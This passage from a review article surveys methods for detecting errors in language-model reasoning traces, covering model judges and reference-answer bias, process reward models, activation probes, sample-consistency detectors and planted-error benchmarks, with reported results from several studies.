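These comparisons involve different traces, and errors may simply be harder to see in traces that reach correct answers. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment that kept each trace unchanged but replaced the "known correct" answer with a false one. They used seven judges, leaving out Kimi K3 because its provider fixes a setting that makes its verdicts vary from run to run.

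For 82 traces with wrong answers, the judges were told that the trace's wrong answer was the correct one. The share they flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer (95% interval 60.2 to 71.1) and 38.9 points lower than with no answer, so the false answer made the judges overlook errors they would otherwise have caught. This happened even with strong judges. With no answer in the prompt, Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of these traces, compared with 19.2% with the false answer. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share fell from 84.1% to 26.8%.

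The effect extended to errors that the judges had already located. In 177 cases, a judge that wasn't given an answer had identified the exact step containing the error. The judges passed the trace in 98 of these cases when given the false answer, but in 2 when given the true answer.

The researchers then did the reverse with 50 clean traces, giving the judges a wrong answer that another model had produced for the same question. The share of traces flagged was 0.580 higher than when the judges had the true answer. In 82.9% of the new flags, the judge blamed a particular step before the conclusion rather than only reporting a mismatch with the supplied answer. Those steps were labeled correct, so the judges had invented errors to explain the mismatch.

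A judge can reasonably trust an answer described as known to be correct, but its score is then hard to interpret because it combines checking the reasoning with checking the conclusion. False reference answers also occur when no experimenter has introduced them. Of the 99 questions that the team reviewed closely, 16 came with an answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. A model that reproduces such an answer will seem correct to a judge that has been given it. Yeadon and colleagues recommend testing judges without the answer and reporting results separately for traces where the conclusion does not reveal the error.

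### Naming the wrong step

Locating the faulty step was much harder than detecting that a trace contained an error. Exact localisation averaged 0.261 over the 107 faulty traces when the judges were not given the known answer. It rose to 0.379 when they were given the answer and to 0.418 when they committed to a verdict before seeing it.

When judges had the known answer, the share of faulty traces they missed entirely fell from 38.3% to 16.5%, but the share in which they named a step after the true first error rose from 20.9% to 34.7%. Judges that reason backwards from the conclusion would produce this pattern, but the experiment cannot confirm that explanation.

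Unclear labels account for part of the low scores. For 19 traces, the physicists, the debating models and the final label all named the same step. On those traces, exact localisation was 0.382 without the answer and 0.632 with it, though the errors were probably also easier to see. Accepting a neighbouring step as correct made no real difference, because it raised the score no more than it would have for randomly placed flags.

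The paper lists several limitations. The finding about correct-answer traces rests on 24 cases, and the lead author had to settle a label in 16 of them. The people and models that labeled the traces had seen the correct answers, which may have led them to overlook subtle errors in traces that ended correctly. Only 50 of the 130 clean traces could be used in the reverse experiment, and Fable 5 returned usable verdicts for only 38 of those. The team had also consulted Fable 5 on about three disputed labels, but excluding that model barely changes the results. The errors were ordinary physics mistakes, so the study does not show how judges would perform against a model trying to deceive them.

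The swap experiment is less exposed to these problems than the rest. Its main comparison uses wrong-answer traces, where the labels are most reliable, and all seven judges shifted far in the same direction.

### Olympiad proofs and newer judges

For mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the problems were open-ended, with no short answer to check. Annotators spent over 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps and found 42% of them wrong. They used a stricter rule than the one for the physics traces, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or on a result that the solution had not properly justified.

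The team tested 29 judges and process reward models without giving them the official solutions. Each score below is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct items and accuracy on incorrect items, as in ProcessBench.

| Judge | Labelling every step | Naming the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
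| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Good scores on the easier ProcessBench, where Llama-3.3-70B had reached 58.0 and the process reward model 78.3, did little to predict performance here. The weak judges failed because they accepted nearly every step. The open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted a general claim that the solution had established for only a single value. *C2-Faith* (2026) describes similar behaviour in o4-mini, which examined steps that researchers had altered. It tended to describe the steps it wrongly accepted as "a valid next step" or something similar, and it pointed to a contradiction or a failed inference when it caught the alteration.

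DeepSeek V4 Flash erred in the opposite direction on the physics traces, so a weak judge can overcount or undercount errors. Only a test on labelled traces from the same subject can show which a given judge does.

Small changes to the instructions also affected judges' scores. Pandit and colleagues asked judges to label every step and then took the first one labelled wrong, instead of asking for the first error directly. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for identifying the first error from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. Longer reasoning also helped gpt-oss-120B, which scored 74.6 on individual steps at its highest reasoning setting and 61.5 at its lowest.

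The study gives mixed evidence on whether models judge their own work more leniently. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. Both Gemini and GPT-5 were worst at finding errors in Gemini's solutions, which suggests that those errors were hard for any judge to find. On the physics traces, Yeadon and colleagues found no significant difference between judges' results on their own model family and on others, though their test could have detected only a large one.

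Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, ran newer models on the *Hard2Verify* solutions. They prompted each model to list specific defects, giving the steps, a severity and a quotation as evidence for each. On individual steps, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, almost the same as GPT-5 in 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is well below its predecessor's 83.1, but the two prompts differ too much for a fair comparison. A judge that reports only specific defects may flag the original mistake and leave out the later steps that depend on it, which are also labelled wrong in *Hard2Verify*. Claude Opus 4.6's results are consistent with this, since 81.7% of the steps it flagged were wrong but it found only 62.5% of the wrong steps.

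Combining several readings recovered many of the missed errors. Wang and colleagues had three copies of gpt-oss-120b read each solution independently and then argue about the defects they found. A moderator that could not see the solution directed the discussion. The group scored 82.3, compared with 69.3 for the best single copy. Judging all 200 solutions this way cost $12.35, compared with $79.13 for one reading by Claude Opus 4.6.

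Most of the benefit came from pooling the judges' flags rather than from the discussion. Treating every flagged step as wrong, even if only one judge flagged it, did better than discussion in two of six panels and worse in four. Majority voting did much worse, finding only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps, because the judges seldom flagged exactly the same ones. Pandit and colleagues also saw almost no benefit from a majority vote over up to 16 quick readings.

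Long traces remain difficult to judge. On DeltaBench's own F1 measure, the panel of three scored 47.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.4, not far above the 40.8 that the best judge scored in 2025.

### Counting errors behind correct answers

Several studies report how often a correct answer comes with faulty reasoning, and their figures range from 16% to 50%.

Guo and colleagues had QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 solve 146 competition problems that ask for a specific answer. The models got 117 right, or 80.1%. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning sound for 58 of these, which is 49.6% of the correct answers and 39.7% of all the problems. They found no sound reasoning for any of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

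Those annotators applied the standard of a written proof. Across the dataset's flawed solutions, the main fault was a logical fallacy in 59.8% and a guess in 34.1%. A solution that reached the right answer by extending a pattern from a few cases would fail here, but would probably pass under the physics rules if it asserted nothing false. The 50% therefore reflects missing rigour as much as error, and is weak evidence of how often these models invent facts.

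*Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used QwQ-32B-Preview to look for the first error in solutions that reached the correct answer on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It flagged an error in 27.3% of these solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model, and in 19.9% after the model was trained with rewards for correct steps as well as correct answers. The paper reports no human check of these flags, so the trained model may have made fewer errors, or the judge may only have flagged fewer. Human annotators for ProcessBench found a wrong step in 18.8% of correct-answer solutions to problems from the same source, though those solutions came from a different mix of models.

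Wang and colleagues had a panel of four open models judge 1,920 solutions by the model nemotron-3-super to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. These traces averaged 13,000 tokens. The panel flagged at least one defect in 505 (33%) of the 1,536 solutions with correct answers.

| Study | Correct answers examined | Share with faulty reasoning | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | 154 | 16% | physicists, debating models and the lead author |
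| Lin and colleagues | about 267 | 27.3% | one model |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,536 | 33% | a panel of models |
| Guo and colleagues | 117 | 50% | mathematics graduate students |

The AIME panel flagged an average of 0.99 defects in solutions with correct answers and 4.86 in solutions with wrong answers. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the flags track the quality of a solution. But the judges may have been able to solve many of the problems themselves, and the physics experiments show how strongly a judge's assessment of the answer can affect its assessment of the steps. Wang and colleagues also warn against taking the defects at face value.

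*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* reports a manual review of the first flagged step in each of 90 sampled solutions. All 90 had reached the correct answer, but the judge, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, had flagged at least one step in each.

| What the flagged step contained | Solutions |
|---|---|
| an error that the solution never corrected | 32 |
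| an error that the solution later corrected | 8 |
| correct reasoning | 21 |
| a plan or a restatement of the problem | 17 |
| text garbled by the way the solution was cut into steps | 12 |

The flag was justified in 40 cases, or 44.4%. In one, the solution wrongly stated that two circles do not meet at the origin, then found the other intersection correctly. About a third of the flags concerned plans, restatements or badly cut text, and preparing the steps better might have prevented many of those.

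That judge is old and small, and the 44.4% does not apply to other judges. But the physics judges, most of them newer, did worse by the same measure. Only about one in five of their flags on correct-answer traces was justified. Most of the flags behind an unchecked figure such as 27.3% or 33% could therefore be false alarms. The figure could also be too low, since judges miss real errors. Correcting it requires knowing how often that judge raises false alarms and how often it misses errors on similar traces.

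## Detectors using internal signals or repeated samples

A model judge needs enough knowledge of a subject to recognise a false statement. Other detectors try to avoid this requirement by measuring the model's uncertainty when it generated the trace. Some use the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token, so they work only on models with open weights. Others sample several traces for the same question and measure how much they disagree.

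These detectors give each item a score, and researchers usually report how well the scores rank items using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen erroneous item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its meaning depends on how errors are labeled in the test set, and most detectors of "reasoning hallucination" are tested on whether the final answer was wrong.

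If the Curie trace were labeled by its final answer, it would count as clean because 44 is correct, and flagging it for the incorrect Kraków birthplace would be scored as a false positive.

### Probes trained on false medical claims

A probe is a small classifier trained on a larger model's activations. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a probe called PULSE on labels that mark erroneous steps. A step is erroneous if at least one factual claim in it is incorrect or unsupported by established knowledge. Repeating an earlier false claim counts as a new error, but a step that draws a valid inference from one is erroneous only if the step itself asserts something false.

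One example question is about the pattern of blood flow that an ultrasound scan shows in the leg veins. The correct answer is monophasic. Step 5 of the trace calls the flow triphasic, step 6 gives a made-up mechanism to explain this, and step 7 repeats the claim. All three steps count as errors, whereas the ProcessBench rule would mark only step 5.

A GPT model labelled 4,348 training steps from 1,173 questions and found errors in 1,132 of the steps (26.0%). Two graduate students then divided the questions between them and checked individual claims against medical or biological references. They reviewed every trace with a wrong answer, but only a sample of the traces with right answers, covering 100 questions and about 400 steps. More than 95% of the labels in that sample were correct. The labelling model was given the correct answers, which may have made it miss errors in traces with right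 answers, and the students did not review most of those traces.

For each layer, the researchers average the activations of all the tokens in a step to get one vector, h. They then measure how much the vector turns and how far it moves between one layer and the next, relative to the total change across the layers used:

turn = angle(hₗ, hₗ₊₁) / angle(h_first, h_last)

movement = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖h_last − h_first‖

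For Qwen2.5-7B, this gives 36 numbers per step, which a small neural network converts into a probability of error. The vectors changed more erratically in incorrect steps, even among steps of similar length and layout.

The table compares PULSE with perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. The probe's training data included no biology questions from the second test set.

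| Model and test | Perplexity, AUROC | PULSE, AUROC | PULSE, sensitivity | PULSE, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 0.611 | 0.739 | 0.857 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biology | 0.478 | 0.727 | 0.683 | 0.361 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 0.531 | 0.753 | 0.682 | 0.445 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 0.609 | 0.793 | 0.684 | 0.606 |

The first row implies a specificity of about 0.52, so the probe flagged nearly half of the correct steps. ReProbe, an earlier probe that uses the activations themselves instead of the changes between layers, did almost as well on that test, with an AUROC of 0.735.

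To check whether the probe had only learned to recognise hedged language, Zhao and colleagues removed every step that contained words such as "may", "possibly" or "unclear". The AUROC hardly changed, falling from 0.746 to 0.744 in medicine and from 0.712 to 0.704 in biology.

The flags also helped decide when the model should look something up. On 1,511 clinical questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 50.3% right without lookups, 55.3% with lookups after random steps and 58.8% with a similar number of lookups after flagged steps. However, GPT-5.1 had written the reference material with access to the correct answers.

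*Trustworthy Reasoning* (Jiao, Zhang and Li, 2025) also targets false statements in intermediate steps, including those that precede a correct answer. Its system, RELIANCE, includes a specialised classifier for fact-checking these steps.

### Updating the verdict as the trace grows

Streaming detection updates its verdict after each step, so it could warn a user or stop the model before the answer arrives. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses step labels to mark sentences that introduce incorrect or unsupported information, and prefix labels to mark whether the trace up to that point has gone wrong and not recovered. If the model later corrects a mistake, the prefix label can return to "clean" while the step label on the original mistake remains.

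Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned both kinds of label after being told whether the final answer was right. The last prefix label only repeated that information, because the model had to label the last prefix "clean" if the answer was right and "hallucinated" if it was wrong. When the answer was wrong, the model also had to identify where the reasoning went wrong.

The researchers discarded traces with inconsistent labels. Experts checked a 5% sample of the rest and agreed with more than 96% of the labels. But information about whether an answer is right can bias how a judge rates the steps, as it did on the physics traces. The step labels may have the same bias, which a probe trained on them would learn.

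The detector combines the activations within each sentence, giving the last token about 2.7 times the weight of the first because later tokens carry information from earlier ones. One probe computes a step score from the combined activations. A second probe uses the same activations and the step score to compute a prefix score, which estimates whether the trace so far has gone wrong. Its training penalises a prefix score that stays low when the step score is high, but not the reverse, so that the prefix score can fall again after a correction.

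| Model | Sentences labelled false | False sentences, AUROC | Wrong final answers, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 0.878 | 0.727 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 0.867 | 0.811 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 13.7% | 0.933 | 0.922 |

The detector correctly classified 78% of Llama's final answers as right or wrong. That is only a little better than the 73.5% it would have scored by labeling every answer wrong.

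The probes caught a smaller share of errors early in a trace, when a warning would be most useful. On Llama's traces, they found only 31% to 34% of the false sentences in the first third, compared with more than 80% in the last third. Precision was about 0.75 throughout. These figures use the same cut-off for every sentence, but the scores ranked sentences better near the beginning (AUROC 0.89) than near the end (0.82). A lower cut-off for early sentences would therefore catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

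In the paper's examples, the prefix score rose quickly after an error but fell slowly after a correction. A user could therefore keep seeing a warning for several sentences after the model fixed its mistake.

### The Reasoning Score

In *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) label whole traces instead of individual steps. Their dataset, ReTruthQA, contains 2,144 traces for 329 questions in mathematics, science and multi-hop reasoning. Two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, generated the traces.

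The researchers looked for traces with a point after which more than 90% of 16 new continuations reached a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini removed those with obviously illogical reasoning. Two annotators then had three to eight minutes to find an error in a trace, and wrong traces they accepted as correct went into the dataset as hallucinations. The hallucination label therefore means a trace is persuasive and leads to a wrong answer, and a trace with a false step but a right answer counts as truthful.

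The detector builds on a technique called the logit lens, which treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last one and converts its activations into probabilities for the next token. The Reasoning Score measures how much the predictions of selected later layers differ from those of the final layer:

R(step) = average of JSD(q_final, qⱼ) over all tokens in the step and all selected layers j

Here q is a set of next-token probabilities, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets are identical and about 0.69 when no token has a nonzero probability in both. If the final layer gave "Warsaw" a probability of 90% and "Kraków" 10%, while an earlier layer gave each 50%, the divergence would be about 0.10.

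A high score means that the model's prediction is still changing in the later layers. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a sign of deep reasoning, and a low score as a sign of shallow pattern-matching. They tested this by adding an irrelevant remark to each of 300 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o judged in which steps the remark had misled the model, and those steps had lower scores than the others.

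Very high scores, like low ones, can accompany errors. When the score jumped sharply from one step to the next, GPT-4o judged the second step correct less often than the first. A simple cut-off would therefore not work for individual steps.

On ReTruthQA, the researchers found two main patterns in the hallucinated traces:

- The score fluctuated more during the early steps. They measured this as the standard deviation divided by the mean.
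- Later steps paid more attention to earlier steps with unusually low or high scores.

They describe the second pattern as backtracking to flawed steps, but they identified those steps by their scores and did not check whether the statements in them were false. The evidence for this pattern therefore depends on the score reliably indicating errors.

The final detector is a weighted sum of the average score, the early fluctuation, the attention measure, and the correlation between the score and perplexity across steps. The table shows its AUROC and the AUROC of GPT-4o as a judge of the smaller model's traces.

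| Subject | Questions | Detector, 7B traces | GPT-4o, 7B traces | Detector, 14B traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics | 57 | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.729 |
| science | 88 | 0.653 | 0.705 | 0.765 |
| multi-hop | 184 | 0.736 | 0.712 | 0.726 |

This test used one hallucinated and one truthful trace per question. With 57 of each, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.88, so the detector's lead over GPT-4o in mathematics could be due to chance.

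### RACE: comparing several traces

*Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduced RACE, which needs only the text of a model's output. Its labels mark wrong final answers, which a language model identifies by comparing them with reference answers.

In RACE, the model being tested writes a main trace and answer, then five more samples. A separate 8-billion-parameter model reduces each trace to the few steps needed for its answer. RACE then adds four scores, each of which rises with the suspected risk of error.

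| Component | What it measures |
|---|---|
| consistency across traces | how likely it is that the other shortened traces contradict each step of the main one, with more weight on steps that matter to the answer |
| answer uncertainty | how widely the sampled answers spread across groups with different meanings |
| fit of trace to answer | how uncertain the sampled answers remain, token by token, once a language model has seen the main shortened trace |
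| coherence | the share of names in the full main trace that are missing from its shortened version |

Answer uncertainty is the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. For five answers, it is 0 if they all agree and about 0.67 if they split three to two, before adjusting for how similar the answers within each group are.

RACE averaged an AUROC of 0.798 across seven reasoning models and four question sets. SINdex, which uses only the answers, averaged 0.763. Including the traces therefore helped, but most of the signal was available from the answers alone.

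Shortening the traces was essential. Comparing full traces for contradictions gave an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.71, probably because reasoning models explore ideas in a different order each time. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, comparing shortened traces gave 0.75 to 0.80 on its own. The coherence score alone gave only 0.51 to 0.57, little better than chance.

But shortening the trace can also remove errors that a reader checking it would want to find. The Kraków birthplace would probably disappear before RACE compared anything. Removing it would raise the coherence score slightly, but so would removing a true name that the answer didn't need.

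The first component computes a probability of contradiction for each step, so it could be used to flag suspicious steps. But Wang and colleagues report results only for answers, and the component's accuracy on steps is unknown.

### Traces that make errors harder to detect

Reasoning can weaken the signals these detectors depend on. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares detection with and without prompts that ask a model to reason first. Its labels mark wrong answers.

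Reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of science questions from 90.5% to 97.7%. But it lowered the AUROC of a detector based on answer-option probabilities from 0.860 to 0.774, because the model became more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones. This may be because a model treats its own argument as evidence. When a model was asked for Walter Matthau's first film, prompting it to reason raised its stated certainty in a wrong answer from 0.2 to 1.0, and the output cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia".

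In the main experiment, the AUROC fell in 440 of 768 combinations (57%) of model, prompt, dataset, labelling method and detector. Reasoning may fix the mistakes that a model was unsure about, leaving errors that are harder to detect. This could explain part of the drop even if reasoning does not hide the signals that detectors use.

Cheng and colleagues found that AUROC fell in 41 of 96 combinations for a detector based on the model's attention, 48 for EigenScore, 56 for SelfCheckGPT-NLI and 64 for perplexity. EigenScore and SelfCheckGPT-NLI both compare repeated samples, so these counts only partly support the paper's conclusion that detectors of that kind held up best.

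Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, found a similar problem in a model's activations. They trained detectors on Qwen3-8B's activations for the same answers with and without the preceding trace. Adding the trace gave mixed results and sometimes made wrong answers harder to detect. They attribute this to differences in the traces' style and route, which can obscure the information about the answer.

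The ARS method measures how easily a model's answer changes. It adds a little random noise to the activations at the last token of the trace and has the model write the answer again. After six such attempts, a language model checks which new answers agree with the original. ARS then trains a simple transformation of the answer's activations that places agreeing answers close together and disagreeing answers further apart. Once this transformation is trained, existing detectors can use the transformed activations without further sampling.

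This training needs no labels for truth, but it assumes that wrong answers are less stable than right ones. The paper states the dependence formally:

detection error ≤ C(1 − η) + e

C is a constant, η is the probability that the transformation places an agreeing answer closer to the original than a disagreeing one, and e is the lowest error rate achievable with a cut-off on stability alone. The error rate e therefore remains even with a perfect transformation, and it includes wrong answers that the noise does not change. On school mathematics problems, stability alone classified answers as right or wrong with 80.7% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were right, because if most were, accepting every answer would also be accurate.

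The study also retested the Reasoning Score detector and RACE. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, first for Qwen3-8B and then for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The ARS results use contrast-consistent search, a detector that learns without truth labels.

| Detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Score detector | 0.561 / 0.566 | 0.565 / 0.511 | 0.576 / 0.617 | 0.505 / 0.565 |
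| RACE | 0.676 / 0.624 | 0.866 / 0.499 | 0.726 / 0.686 | 0.630 / 0.536 |
| ARS | 0.866 / 0.809 | 0.885 / 0.889 | 0.904 / 0.747 | 0.787 / 0.864 |

The Reasoning Score detector did much worse here than on ReTruthQA. This suggests that the patterns do not generalize well to other data, although the two tests measure different things because ReTruthQA contains only wrong answers with persuasive reasoning.

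In the retest, RACE scored 0.499 on TriviaQA with the DeepSeek model, compared with 0.818 in its own paper for the same model and dataset. Eight other methods in the retest, including a supervised probe on the original activations, also scored between 0.48 and 0.53 in that setting. So many low scores suggest a problem with the set-up, such as its labels or output format, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well RACE works.

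Zhang and colleagues use the trace only as context for the answer. A false claim that does not influence the answer would not make the answer less stable, so ARS would be unlikely to detect the claim.

### Errors that appear in every sample

All of these detectors assume that a false claim varies between samples or leaves a detectable signal inside the model. The assumption is reasonable for guesses. A model that does not know where Curie was born might write Kraków in one trace and Łódź in the next, and the contradiction would reveal the guess. An error that a model makes only in the context of one trace should also be detectable, because fresh samples would probably contradict it.

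A detector that compares samples can miss a misconception because the model tends to repeat it. If each fresh sample has probability q of repeating a false claim from the main trace, the chance that five independent samples all repeat it is q⁵. This is 3% for a claim that the model repeats half the time. It is 77% for one that the model repeats 95% of the time, so the detector would usually find nothing wrong with that claim.

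The published examples include errors close to this second kind. For the question about Walter Matthau's first film, the correct answer appeared in only 1 of 20 samples in one test and 3 of 15 in another. In an example from the RACE paper, three of four outputs wrongly gave New York as the headquarters of a company founded by Robert Smith. Their traces named different companies, so comparing the reasoning could reveal a problem that was not visible in the answers. If the model had confidently named the same wrong company each time, the problem would not have been visible in the traces either.

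Gekhman and colleagues' audit found at least one clean trace for nearly every question, which suggests that many invented facts vary from sample to sample. But a clean trace may have left out the subject that the other traces got wrong, in which case it would not contradict them.

Internal signals could catch false claims that a model asserts every time, if the model processes them differently from true ones. The PULSE results are the most relevant evidence, because their labels mark false claims and the signal remains when hedged steps are removed. However, a probe could reach an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79 by recognising subjects on which the model often makes mistakes, without distinguishing true from false claims within a subject. The reported scores also combine guesses and misconceptions, so a probe could do well on guesses and miss misconceptions entirely.

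A direct test would take steps that people had labelled false, sample many answers to each question, and group the errors by how often the model repeats them. If a probe's sensitivity remained high for errors that appear in every sample, the probe would be detecting something that comparing samples cannot. The test would also need true statements on the same subjects, repeated just as often, to check that the probe was not just responding to the topic.

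## Experiments with planted errors and re-asked facts

When people or models label the errors in an existing trace, the labels may be wrong, and they don't explain why the model made the errors. Researchers can address the first problem by planting an error in a correct trace, for example by changing Marie Curie's birthplace from Warsaw to Kraków, so that they know which step is false. To address the second, they can take a false statement from a trace and ask the same model about that fact on its own. If the model wrote "Kraków" in its trace but answers "Warsaw" when asked separately, the error was not due to a lack of knowledge.

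### Planting an error in a correct solution

*C2-Faith* starts from 450 solutions in PRM800K in which human annotators had marked every step correct. A language model rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the step before, for example by reversing a comparison or swapping two quantities. The other steps stayed the same. The judges also read the unaltered solutions, which gave a count of false alarms.

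The three judges reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions but named the right step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the unaltered solutions. GPT-4.1 flagged 89% of the altered solutions and 55% of the unaltered ones, so its balanced accuracy was only 0.67. Testing it on altered solutions alone would have made it look much more accurate.

Missing steps were harder to notice. When the researchers deleted 70% of the middle steps, the judges still gave the solutions about 3 out of 4 for completeness. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which tested six models on reasoning about images, also found that omissions were the hardest planted errors to detect.

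Song, Su and colleagues built a larger test, *PRMBench* (2025). GPT-4o rewrote correct PRM800K solutions to contain particular faults, such as a false statement, a contradiction between steps or a missing condition. The 6,216 test cases average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are faulty. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and accepted just over 92% of the changes, so even planted errors can be mislabeled.

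The table compares scores on *PRMBench* with scores on ProcessBench, whose errors are natural. The last column covers only planted statements that contradict established facts.

| Detector | ProcessBench | *PRMBench*, overall | *PRMBench*, false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 68.8 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 68.2 | 73.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 66.8 | 72.0 |

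Most detectors score lower on PRMBench than on ProcessBench, but the two tests use different scales, so the gap does not show that planted errors are harder to find. On ProcessBench, a detector only has to find the first wrong step, while PRMBench combines two F1 scores for individual steps. Random guessing scores 50 on PRMBench, and people scored 83.8 overall. PRMBench also counts redundant steps as faults, even if they make no false claim.

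The rankings are easier to compare. GPT-4o came last on natural errors but beat QwQ-32B-Preview on planted ones, perhaps because GPT-4o had written the planted errors. Detectors trained on PRM800K may also have an advantage, since they could have seen the original solutions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes such detectors from its *PRMBench* comparison.

An overall score can also hide a model's tendency to accept most steps, including faulty ones. The process reward model ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but caught only 21.2% of the faulty ones. GPT-4o accepted 82.9% of the correct steps and caught 58.2% of the faulty ones.

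### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

The main objection to planting errors is that models may make different errors from the planted ones, in different places. An edited step can also contradict the text that follows it, which reveals the error. Suppose a researcher changes the subtraction in the Curie trace to "1911 − 1867 = 45" but leaves the next sentence, "so she was 44", unchanged. A model that had made the same mistake would probably have continued with "so she was 45".

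Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) directly compared planted errors with models' natural errors in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training traces contained planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. To test a model, they cut a trace off immediately after its first error and checked whether the model continued with the same phrase. The natural errors came from a version of the same model trained only on correct traces.

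| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma-3-1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The planted multiplication errors were realistic. For each of 100 natural errors per model, the researchers generated 10,000 planted ones at the same step, and in at least 95% of cases one of them matched the natural error exactly. The difference therefore probably lay in where the errors occurred, not in the wrong lines themselves. A model makes natural errors at points where it is already likely to produce the wrong result, and the same tendency can affect its check. Even when the models recognised an error, they often wrote the same wrong step again.

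This is strong evidence against using planted errors to measure how well a model checks its own work. It is weaker evidence about separate judges, which may not have the same tendency. The models were also very small.

Two other studies found smaller differences, though neither makes as direct a comparison. In *FG-PRM*, Li, Luo and Du (2024) trained detectors on planted errors in mathematics. Their detector for steps that contradict the problem statement had an F1 of 0.49 on planted errors and 0.53 on natural errors in ChatGPT's solutions. The two sets may have different proportions of faulty steps, which would affect F1, but the detector's performance clearly did not drop sharply on natural errors.

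In *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) planted 60 misstated rules in engineering solutions with correct answers. Four model judges each caught at most about a third of them, and the programs that check numbers caught none. In a separate set of solutions without planted errors, experts marked flawed steps in solutions that had correct answers. The arithmetic check and a model judge together found 36% of these steps, though the kinds of error differed from the planted ones.

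The argument for planting errors is that natural errors can rarely be labeled with certainty, as the disagreements over the physics traces showed. Planting an error fixes its location in advance, and the original solution serves as a matched control. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) planted errors because natural ones would have been hard to control across the six trace layouts it compared.

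But only the planted step is certain to be wrong, and only if someone has checked that the edit made it false. The original solution may contain errors that its annotators missed, so some of the apparent false alarms in *C2-Faith* could be real errors.

It is best to test a detector on both planted and natural errors. A detector that misses obvious planted errors is unlikely to be useful, but finding them doesn't show that it will also find natural ones. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds to test error detection in models that translate business problems into equations and code. It uses 484 correct cases to count false alarms, 1,266 planted errors to test localisation, and 6,292 expert-labelled natural outputs to test detection in practice.

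### False premises in a restricted subject

In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted false statements in the question instead of the trace, so they knew which premises were false but the model still produced its own reasoning about them. All the questions concerned Requests for Comments (RFCs), the public documents that specify internet protocols, so they could check claims against a fixed set of texts.

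DeepSeek-R1 wrote "why" questions that each contained three false statements, then answered each question five times. One question was why network nodes must verify a checksum (a number used to detect transmission errors) to stop attackers from forging an authentication code. In its trace, the model wrote that the authentication code should provide this protection itself and questioned why the checksum would matter. It then looked for a reason and defended the false premise.

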